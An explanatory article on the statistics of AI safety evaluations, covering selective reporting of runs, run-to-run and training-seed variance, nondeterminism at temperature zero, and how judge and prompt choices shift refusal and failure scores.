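# Judging AI safety tests by all the runs that were made, not only the one reported

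## What does a single reported score leave out?

A safety test of a language model is a set of requests or tasks that testers put to the model to measure how often it does something harmful, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The companies that build these models run safety tests before a release and publish some of the results in a system card, a long document that comes out with the model. Regulators, customers and other researchers see each result as a percentage, and they can't tell from that percentage whether the developer ran the test once or thirty times.

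A single score can mislead because scores vary between runs. A model can give two different answers to the same question, and testers make dozens of small choices (how to word the instructions, who or what grades the answers, which version of the model to test) that raise or lower the score. If a developer runs a test many times and publishes the most favourable score, that score will tend to make the model look safer than it is. Medicine and psychology had a similar problem long before AI did, when trials and experiments went unpublished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to AI testing in January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests as only beginning to emerge.

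### How a test works

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source program for testing language models, divides a test into a dataset, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer. One example in its documentation is a puzzle about belief, in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry and the model must say where she will look for it. The solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A language model also does the grading, because the answers are too wordy for a simple text match. Removing the self-criticism could change the score, even though the puzzle would be the same.

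Each question, request or task in a test is an item, and one answer by the model to one item is a sample. (Inspect's documentation uses "sample" for an item.) A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token. A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of draws, so the same seed should in principle reproduce the same answer, but in practice it may not. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests.

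Each test item is placed in a prompt template, the fixed wording that contains the instructions. The template may include a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A judge, either a person or another model, grades the answers. Tests of agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser, also use a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results.

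A configuration is the full set of fixed choices (model version, prompt wording, temperature, judge, tools and hardware). A run is one execution of the test over all its items in one configuration. An attempt is any run that somebody started, whether they reported it, discarded it or stopped it early. The reported run is the one whose score the public sees.

Changing the test configuration can change a score considerably even when the model stays the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported results on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. On the company's consumer website, with a nearly final version of the product's system prompt, it did so 99.53% of the time.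 The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, which differ by a factor of eleven. The scores also depended on the grading, which Anthropic had deliberately made conservative, so it flagged many answers that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. Anthropic published both rates, but a reader who saw only one would have had a quite different idea of the model.

### What the number is supposed to estimate

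Steph Batalis, a biochemist writing with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that readers should treat safety tests as experiments. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports. The first question concerns what statisticians call the estimand, the exact quantity that a score is meant to estimate.

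In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports error rates on a test that it built around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the rates do not represent average traffic. A 5% failure rate on such a test would not mean that one conversation in twenty goes wrong, though it is easy to misread it that way. A score's margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the institute's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

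The margin of error starts from the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the quantity it estimates, given the luck of the draw. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, set out the arithmetic for language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. For a test in which each answer either fails or does not, with a failure rate $\bar{s}$ over $n$ independent items, the standard error is

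$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

If a model fails 50 of 1,000 test items, its score is 5%, and the standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. Using four times as many items would halve the standard error. If the items come in related groups, such as one question translated into ten languages, this formula underestimates the standard error. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test was about three times what the formula gave.

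A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some stated assumption were true. Suppose a sceptic holds that a model fails on 10% of requests, and a run over 50 items produces one failure. If the sceptic is right, such a run will produce one failure or none about 3.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.034. By convention, researchers count anything below 0.05 as "statistically significant" evidence against the assumption. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the sceptic is right.

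The interval and the p-value are valid only if the tester would have reported the run whatever its result.

### From the pilot to the published number

Consider a team that wants to know how often a new model helps with harmful requests. The team is invented, but its steps are ordinary, and most of them follow the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (The guide is about tests of capability and leaves tests of refusal outside its scope, but the mechanics carry over.)

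The team begins with a pilot on a handful of items. The judge marks a refusal as harmful because it repeats the request, so the team rewrites the grading instructions and runs the pilot again. The team then tries different prompts and settings. The guide recommends tuning on perhaps 70–80% of the test items and keeping the other 20–30% unseen for the final score. It describes tuning on the items behind the reported result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also recommends that testers record which settings they tried and discarded.

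Full test runs routinely crash, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* describes ways to deal with this. Testers using Inspect can resume a broken run, keeping the finished answers and redoing only the failed items. They can also let the run finish with, say, up to 10% of its items in error, and by default those items get no score. Either option can change the result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers would be harmful, that harmful answers tend to be long, and that 20 of them hit a time limit and drop out. The failure rate falls from 5% to 30 in 980, or 3.1%, even though nobody has done anything dishonest. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that if certain kinds of item crash more often, they get "re-rolled" more often and may end up with a better chance of success. Errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. One setting treats a refusal by the provider's content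 filter as an error, which can remove some of the safest responses from the count on a test of harmful requests.

The first complete run scores worse than the previous model did. The team reads transcripts, finds a fault in the judge, fixes it and runs the test again. Meanwhile, training continues, and each snapshot that developers save along the way, called a checkpoint, is a slightly different model that the team could test. Anthropic reports results from the final checkpoint unless it states otherwise. Only one number from all these runs goes into the system card, and it may later change. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

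Any of the attempts along the way can drop out of sight for a good reason or a bad one.

| Attempt | Dropped for a reason unrelated to its score | Dropped because of its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | It covered five items, with an unfinished judge | It covered the whole test, and the team called it a pilot afterwards |
| Crashed run | A server failed overnight | The team stopped it halfway because failures were piling up |
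| Run with another prompt | The product will never use that prompt | The team tried six prompts and kept the one with the fewest failures |
| Run on another checkpoint | The company had already ruled out releasing that checkpoint | The checkpoint scored badly on this same test |
| First of two full runs | The judge had a fault that the team would have fixed anyway | The score was over the limit and the team hoped for a better draw |

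The check for telling the columns apart is whether the team would still have dropped the run if its score had been good. Honest people can fail this check without noticing, because they look for bugs after a disappointing result but not after a pleasing one. Suppose a judge looks at 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. It misses 10 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, so it reports 50 failures, the correct total. The team rereads only the flagged answers and clears the 10 harmless ones. Each correction is right, but the reported failure rate drops from an accurate 5% to 4%, which is too low because the 10 missed answers are still not counted.

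Sometimes the selection is deliberate and the rules permit it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers side by side. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a few favoured companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the best one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) recounts that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model this way before one release. An outside auditor sees only the one submitted score and cannot tell how many other variants were tested. The case shows that a leading company had the means and the motive to pick from many attempts, but because the Arena measures popularity, it does not show that anyone does the same with safety tests.

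Like developers, researchers who invent a way of attacking models have a motive to report selectively. They want to show that the attack works, and may leave out the models on which it failed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety testing goes wrong, concludes that neither academic attack papers nor companies' safety reports are an unbiased census, and that the bias need not point the same way in each.

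Much of the missing material probably still exists. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every test it runs, including failed and interrupted ones. A retry creates a new file and leaves the old one in place, and the built-in function for changing a score keeps the earlier value and can record who changed it and why. These logs provide most of what a complete record needs, which is every attempt with its configuration, its results and the reason for any exclusion. But Inspect saves them by default to a folder on the tester's own machine, and publishing them is a separate decision.

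### Twenty runs of one test

Suppose a safety test contains 500 harmful requests, and a model wrongly answers each one with probability 4%, independently of its other answers and of any earlier run. Its developer runs the test 20 times in the same configuration. The developer's own rule allows release if a run shows a failure rate of at most 3%, or 15 wrong answers, but does not specify which run.

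This is simpler than real testing, where some requests are much harder to handle than others and related requests fail together. Because it is simpler, runs differ only by chance, and we know the right answer, which is that the true failure rate is above the limit.

Suppose the system card reports only that 14 of 500 answers were harmful, or 2.8%. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 runs should ask how many runs there were, since that determines how much room there was for luck. The reader should also ask how the runs differed, because a spread across six different prompts means something different from a spread due to chance. The last things to ask are who chose the reported run and whether they had already seen the scores. Here there were 20 runs that differed only by chance, and the developer chose one after seeing all the scores.

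## How much does a score change when the same test is repeated?

The 20 runs of the invented test differ only by chance, and the standard-error formula gives how much they typically differ. For a 4% failure rate over 500 requests, the standard error is 0.88 percentage points, so about two runs in three will land between 3.1% and 4.9%.

The runs vary this much because every request in the example has the same 4% chance of a harmful answer. If the model instead always answered the same 20 requests harmfully and always refused the other 480, it would score exactly 4% on every run, and the developer would learn nothing from 19 reruns. The formula would still correctly give 0.88 points, but the uncertainty would come from the choice of requests. Another set of 500 requests of the same kind might have contained 12 that the model answers harmfully, or 30.

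### Prediction noise and data noise

Prediction noise is variation that arises because the model answers the same items differently each time. Data noise is variation that arises because the test holds these items and not others of the same kind. Most real tests have both, and the law of total variance shows how they add up. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) If $p_i$ is the probability that the model fails on item $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities over $n$ items, then

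$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

The left side is the quantity inside the standard-error formula. The data variance is large when some items are much harder for the model than others, and the prediction variance is large when the model's answers to many items change from run to run. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the equation. The first term is the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar{p}^2$, the second is $\bar{p}$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the averages of $p_i^2$ cancel.

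Miller applied this split to language models in 2024 and used it to work out what repetition achieves. If testers draw $K$ samples for each item and average them, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right)/n}$$

Repeating the test therefore reduces only the prediction noise. The table applies the formula to three models that each fail 4% of the time on 500 requests. In the last two columns, the score serves as an estimate of the failure rate on all requests of this kind.

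| How the 4% comes about | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of one run | Standard error of the average of 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request fails 4% of the time | 0.88 points | 0.88 points | 0.20 points |
| 40 requests fail half the time, the rest never | 0.63 points | 0.88 points | 0.62 points |
| 20 requests always fail, the rest never | 0 | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |

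The middle row is probably the most realistic. In it, 19 extra runs cut the standard error by less than a third. Further runs would reduce it very little, and only more requests would help. Miller gives the example of a test whose items are spread evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial. Compared with one sample per item, two cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

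A developer who runs the same 500 requests 20 times has 10,000 answers. Putting 10,000 into the simple formula would be a mistake, because it treats 20 answers to one request as if they were answers to 20 different requests. For the middle row, the formula would then give 0.20 points, when the correct figure is 0.62.

Whether data noise matters depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. Data noise doesn't matter there, because a learner needs to know only those questions. The requests in a safety test almost always stand in for countless others that people might send, so the margin of error should include data noise. A developer who reports only the spread between runs leaves it out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench,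 a test of agents, for doing this.

The spread between a few run totals is also a poor measure of prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-item test and estimated the noise in two ways, from the five totals and from how often the answer to each item changed. The item-by-item estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller. A log of every answer is therefore much more useful for estimating this noise than a list of scores.

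### Related items and paired comparisons

All of this assumes independent items, and translations or rewordings of one request are not independent. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. If a cluster is a group of related items, and $d_i$ is the score on item $i$ minus the overall score, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} d_i\, d_j$$

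The added sum includes every pair of items from the same cluster once. It grows when items in a cluster tend to fail together, and it is close to zero when they fail independently. Miller found the threefold difference on DROP, a reading test that asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, while on RACE-H it rose by only a tenth. In the extreme case, the 500 requests in the invented test would be 50 requests, each in ten translations that always fail together. The test would then hold only 50 independent pieces of information, and its standard error would be 2.8 points.

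Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the previous one, and they can remove some of the noise from that comparison without running more tests. Suppose that two models each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 items. If an analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is 0.97 points, and a difference must reach about 1.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. But if 40 of the failures are on the same items, the models differ on only 20 items, and only those items help show which model is safer. Taking the difference item by item, which is called a paired comparison, gives a standard error of 0.45 points, so a difference of about 0.9 points is enough. Miller recommends this method whenever two models have answered the same items, but it requires the result on each item, so an outsider can't use it with only two published percentages.

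Pairing can remove only data noise, because two models may find the same item difficult but their random draws are separate. Averaging over repeated samples removes only prediction noise. Wang shows the effect of combining both methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a typical pair of models that solve about half of them.

| Method of comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
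| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one sample per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many samples | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one sample per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. In paired comparisons, prediction noise usually exceeds the remaining data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. The balance depends on the temperature. On one coding test, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was about the same. Repeated runs are therefore often worthwhile for deciding which of two models is better, even though they may do little to reduce the margin of error of a single score.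 However, all of Wang's tests have right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not account for clusters. The balance could be different for refusals, especially for a model that refuses nearly every request with near certainty.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, because this changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 30% of the time at its normal temperature, and the first token determines whether the answer is harmful. At temperature zero, the model will always choose the safer token, so the score will leave out a risk that users still face at the normal temperature. A request with a 60% risk will count as a certain failure. Setting the temperature to zero can also turn prediction noise into data noise, which repeating the test doesn't reduce. In one of Miller's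 examples, it triples this part of the variance.

Answers can also vary at temperature zero, as the international network's guide warns. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes a vast number of sums for each token, and the server's software splits them up differently depending on how many users' requests it is processing together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making models repeatable, describes how the tiny discrepancies spread through the model's layers and eventually change a token. This can happen only where two tokens were almost equally likely, but the model then continues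 from a different text.

In a September 2025 post, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a repeated request can get a different result because it is processed in a batch with other requests, and the batch depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains their argument, including the point that the same batch can give the same result every time. The post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes at length, rejects the common explanation that parallel processors inside a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time. He and his colleagues point out that the usual calculations contain almost no steps where that order matters. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, other people's requests can even affect which sub-networks a token goes to.

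He's team also published versions of the calculations whose results don't depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. These versions give identical results only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. A tester who uses a company's model over the internet usually can't check whether any of these have changed.

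### Repeated runs of agents

Small differences between runs can grow more when the test is of an agent, because each step an agent takes depends on the ones before. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to fix. They tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

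The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and in some it was larger. Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the scaffolds. Temperature also changed some agents' average scores. DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold.

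In the transcripts for one task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for a particular class in the code, while the other planned to look through the source code more generally. The first put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero only delayed the split between a typical pair of runs, from the fifth token at the normal temperature to the 56th.

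Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These counts account only for prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% with the second scaffold, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 2.1 points at that score, so about half of the variance came from the choice of tasks. That half doesn't show up in the differences between ten runs on the same 500 tasks.

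These three models are well behind the best of late 2026, but stronger models' scores vary by similar amounts across repeated runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents make successive changes to 32 web applications, grades each model from 0 to 1. Over three full runs, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Those two finished 0.001 apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, and the true value could plausibly be half the estimate or six times as large. On the tool-use test *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's score varied by 1.2 points between runs. When the judge graded one fixed set of the model's transcripts three times, the score still varied by almost 1 point, so some of the variation between runs may come from the judge rather than the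 model.

The result on a single task is much less stable than the total. In *GameAnything* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built 40 games twice under the same conditions. The standard deviation of its score on each game averaged 7.6 points, yet it ranked second among the models both times. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, although 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Such changes are less likely to cancel out on a small test. On the 65 tasks of *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), the standard deviation between runs reached 5.9 points for one of nine agents.

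All of these tests measure capability. They are directly relevant to safety claims that a model cannot do a dangerous task, because developers test for dangerous abilities in much the same way.

### Repeated runs of refusal tests

Whether a model refuses a harmful request also varies from run to run, at least in small models. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

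Those percentages overstate how much change a tester would see when repeating one configuration. A request counts as changed if even one of its 20 answers differs, and the 20 settings include four temperatures. With the temperature fixed, answers changed across five seeds on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Many changes were between refusal and partial help. The average share of changed requests across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as compliance.

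Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. For Llama 3.1 this happened with only 1 request in 643. Larsen can't fully separate the judge's inconsistency from changes in the models' answers, because the check works only when the answers are identical. The changes were also concentrated in certain topics. In an analysis of Llama 3.1, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. The study shows that whether a model refuses can depend on chance, but not how often this happens with a much larger model that has had more safety training.

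A high rate of changed decisions doesn't imply an unstable score. Even if the model decided a tenth of Larsen's requests by coin toss, the score over all 876 requests would have a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of six Arabic-language models of up to 375 billion parameters, ran each model three times on each test. On the safety tests, where refusal and safety rates were above 92%, no standard deviation exceeded 0.7 points. Half a point matters little when the score is 93%, but a great deal to a developer whose limit is a failure rate of 1%, or to anyone who wants to know whether the model will refuse one particular request.

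### Training the model again

A model's score also depends on chance during training, which rerunning the test on the finished model can't reveal. A random seed sets some of the starting values and the order of the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions at temperature zero. The researchers had spent weeks comparing training data and methods, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores. They estimated that the variation from training was about twice the error from the choice of questions, though with only three versions its standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

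Safety scores vary with the training seed too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of teaching an 8-billion-parameter model when to refuse. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by up to 2.3 points between seeds, and the rate of needless refusals by up to 8 points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 150 small models. In that experiment, the choice of training data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the particular run of initial training for 32%, and the seed of the later safety training for 19%.

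Variation between training runs adds no uncertainty about a model that already exists, because users get that one checkpoint. It matters when a developer claims that a safety training method works, or relies on old test results for a model it has since retrained. Such claims need evidence from several training runs, which few can afford. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

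## How much does a score depend on the prompt, the judge and the setup?

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when the configuration stays the same. Two careful teams testing the same model would probably word the instructions differently, choose different judges and use different machines, and neither would be wrong. Each team could repeat its own test a hundred times without finding out that the other gets a different score. In the invented test, where the developer may release its model if the failure rate is 3% or less, choosing a slightly strict judge over a slightly lenient one could determine whether release is allowed.

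### Splitting the variance among its sources

Educational researchers faced this problem with human examiners. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats a score as a sum of contributions from several sources. The mark on a school essay depends on the essay, how strict the examiner is, whether this examiner likes this particular essay, and luck. Researchers have several examiners mark the same essays, ideally more than once, and estimate how much variance each source adds. They can then predict the error of an untried marking scheme.

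Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models each grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences in strictness between judges contributed 4,048 to the variance in scores, disagreement about particular essays 3,471, differences between one judge's repeated gradings 1,877, and disagreement about essay topics 245.

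If one judge grades an essay once, the grade will typically be 98 points away from the average that all such judges would give. The 98 is the square root of the sum of these four numbers. If the same judge grades the essay three times, only one of the four, the 1,877, shrinks to a third, and the error is still 92 points. Having three different judges grade it once each costs about the same but cuts all four numbers to a third, which lowers the error to 57 points.

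Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds a version of the theory for tests of language models under the name "total evaluation error". The score for item $i$, with prompt wording $v$, temperature $h$ and judge $m$, is

$$Y = \mu + \underbrace{\alpha_i + \phi_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m}_{\text{one source}} + \underbrace{(\alpha\phi)_{iv} + (\alpha\tau)_{ih} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\phi\tau)_{vh} + (\phi\lambda)_{vm}}_{\text{two sources combined}} + \underbrace{\epsilon + \rho}_{\text{remainder}}$$

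Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and every other term is a departure from it. A term in brackets is an interaction, an effect that appears only for a particular combination of two things. When testers average over $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repetitions, each term's variance is divided by the value in the last column.

| Term | What it stands for | Divisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha_i$ | Some items produce more failures than others | $N$ |
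| $\phi_v$ | One wording raises the score across the board | $V$ |
| $\tau_h$ | Temperature raises or lowers the score across the board | None, as testers fix the temperature |
| $\lambda_m$ | One judge is stricter across the board | $M$ |
| $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ | A wording matters for some items only | $N \times V$ |
| $(\alpha\tau)_{ih}$ | Temperature matters for some items only | $N$ |
| $(\alpha\lambda)_{im}$ | Judges disagree about particular items | $N \times M$ |
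| $(\phi\tau)_{vh}$ | Temperature matters more with some wordings | $V$ |
| $(\phi\lambda)_{vm}$ | A wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient | $V \times M$ |
| $\epsilon$ | More complicated combinations | $N \times V \times M$ |
| $\rho$ | The result changes on repetition | $N \times V \times M \times R$ |

Messing treats the items and wordings as random draws from a larger pool, and the judges and temperatures as deliberate choices. But the projected interval also allows for other judges the tester might have chosen. It is therefore too wide for a claim about one particular panel of judges, and in simulations it contained the right answer 99–100% of the time instead of 95%.

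### Why adding items does not help

Four of the divisors in the table don't contain $N$, so adding items doesn't shrink those terms. A judge that is strict on every item shifts the average of 50,000 items as much as the average of 50, and so does a wording that raises every score. The usual standard error omits these terms and keeps shrinking as the test grows, so the confidence interval narrows around a number that may be wrong.

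Suppose that in the invented test, equally defensible judges would give failure rates that average 4%, which is the true rate, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The developer uses one judge and calculates a 95% interval in the usual way.

| Requests | Usual standard error | Standard error including the judge | How often the "95%" interval contains the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
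| 500 | 0.88 points | 1.33 points | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.44 points | 1.09 points | 57% |
| 50,000 | 0.09 points | 1.00 points | 14% |

Three judges on the original 500 requests would give a standard error of 1.05 points, almost as good as one judge on 50,000 requests. (This ignores disagreement about particular requests, which would raise all the figures a little.)

Messing found the same pattern in 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which three language-model judges graded using five wordings each. Intervals based on one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons per model. With 2,000, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings.

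The arithmetic also explains why published figures for the importance of judges differ so much. In Sunkavalli's data, the judge's strictness makes up 16.7% of the variance of a single grade. If one judge grades all 977 essays once each, strictness makes up about 96% of the variance of the average grade, because almost everything else averages out.

A developer can avoid the problem by reporting only "the failure rate according to this judge with these instructions". The usual interval is correct for that narrower claim, but that rate is not what most readers of a system card want to know.

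### How much the judge matters

Messing's safety analysis uses AILuminate, a test from the non-profit consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. He took four models' responses to 36 requests; the models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each pair of a request and a response counts as one item, and he dropped three of the 144 items, which left 141. Three judges labelled every item as safe or unsafe, with several wordings of their instructions.

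Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Their disagreements about particular items added 16.7%, and wordings that affected the judges differently added 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and the overall effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Across this analysis and one of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so a correct confidence interval would be roughly two to three times as wide.

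Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary, but the combined share of the three judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out. Almost all of the disagreement concerned a small minority of borderline responses, since 94% of the labels were "safe". MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work, has since replaced the group of judges in AILuminate with a single grader that always gives the same label to the same response. This removes the random part of the grading error, but not any consistent bias, such as being too lenient.

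A tester can use estimates like these to decide how many wordings, judges and repetitions are worth paying for. Messing projects that going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5% or so, at 120 times the original cost.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose a cheaper remedy, which is to hand out the answers to a panel of judges in rotation. With five judges and 500 answers, each judge grades 100. If testers instead pick $K$ judges at random from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$ and have them grade everything, the judges add

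$$\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

to the variance of the average score, where $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance of strictness within the panel. The number of items doesn't appear here either, and the expression reaches zero only when the whole panel takes part. Rotation brings in the whole panel for the price of one judge.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with grades from 1 to 10. Five models answered the questions and also judged one another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, with one judge and one answer per question, the judge added 0.427 to the variance of the average score, and everything else together added about 0.015. For all five models, the judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance. Qwen 2.5, which the panel rated weakest, tied for first place when it did the grading.

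With five gradings per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials. This fell to 27% when all five judges graded one answer to each question, and to 20% when the judges rotated over five answers. Rotation does better because it also averages out some prediction noise, but it cancels only the differences in average strictness between the judges on the panel. If the judges all overlook the same kind of harmful answer, rotating them won't reveal it.

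### Why repetition sharpens a biased estimate

The more common precaution is to have one judge grade everything several times. Sunkavalli preregistered a study of how much this achieves, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The study covered 2,377 essays, including a second set in English.

Most judges were very consistent, with nine of the twelve reaching the usual threshold for reliability after a single grading and the other three after two. But on the Brazilian essays, their average grades ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it. On the English essays, the most and least severe judges differed by 15–33% of the scale, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge was further from a human rater than the second human was. As Sunkavalli notes, repeated grading makes a biased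 estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

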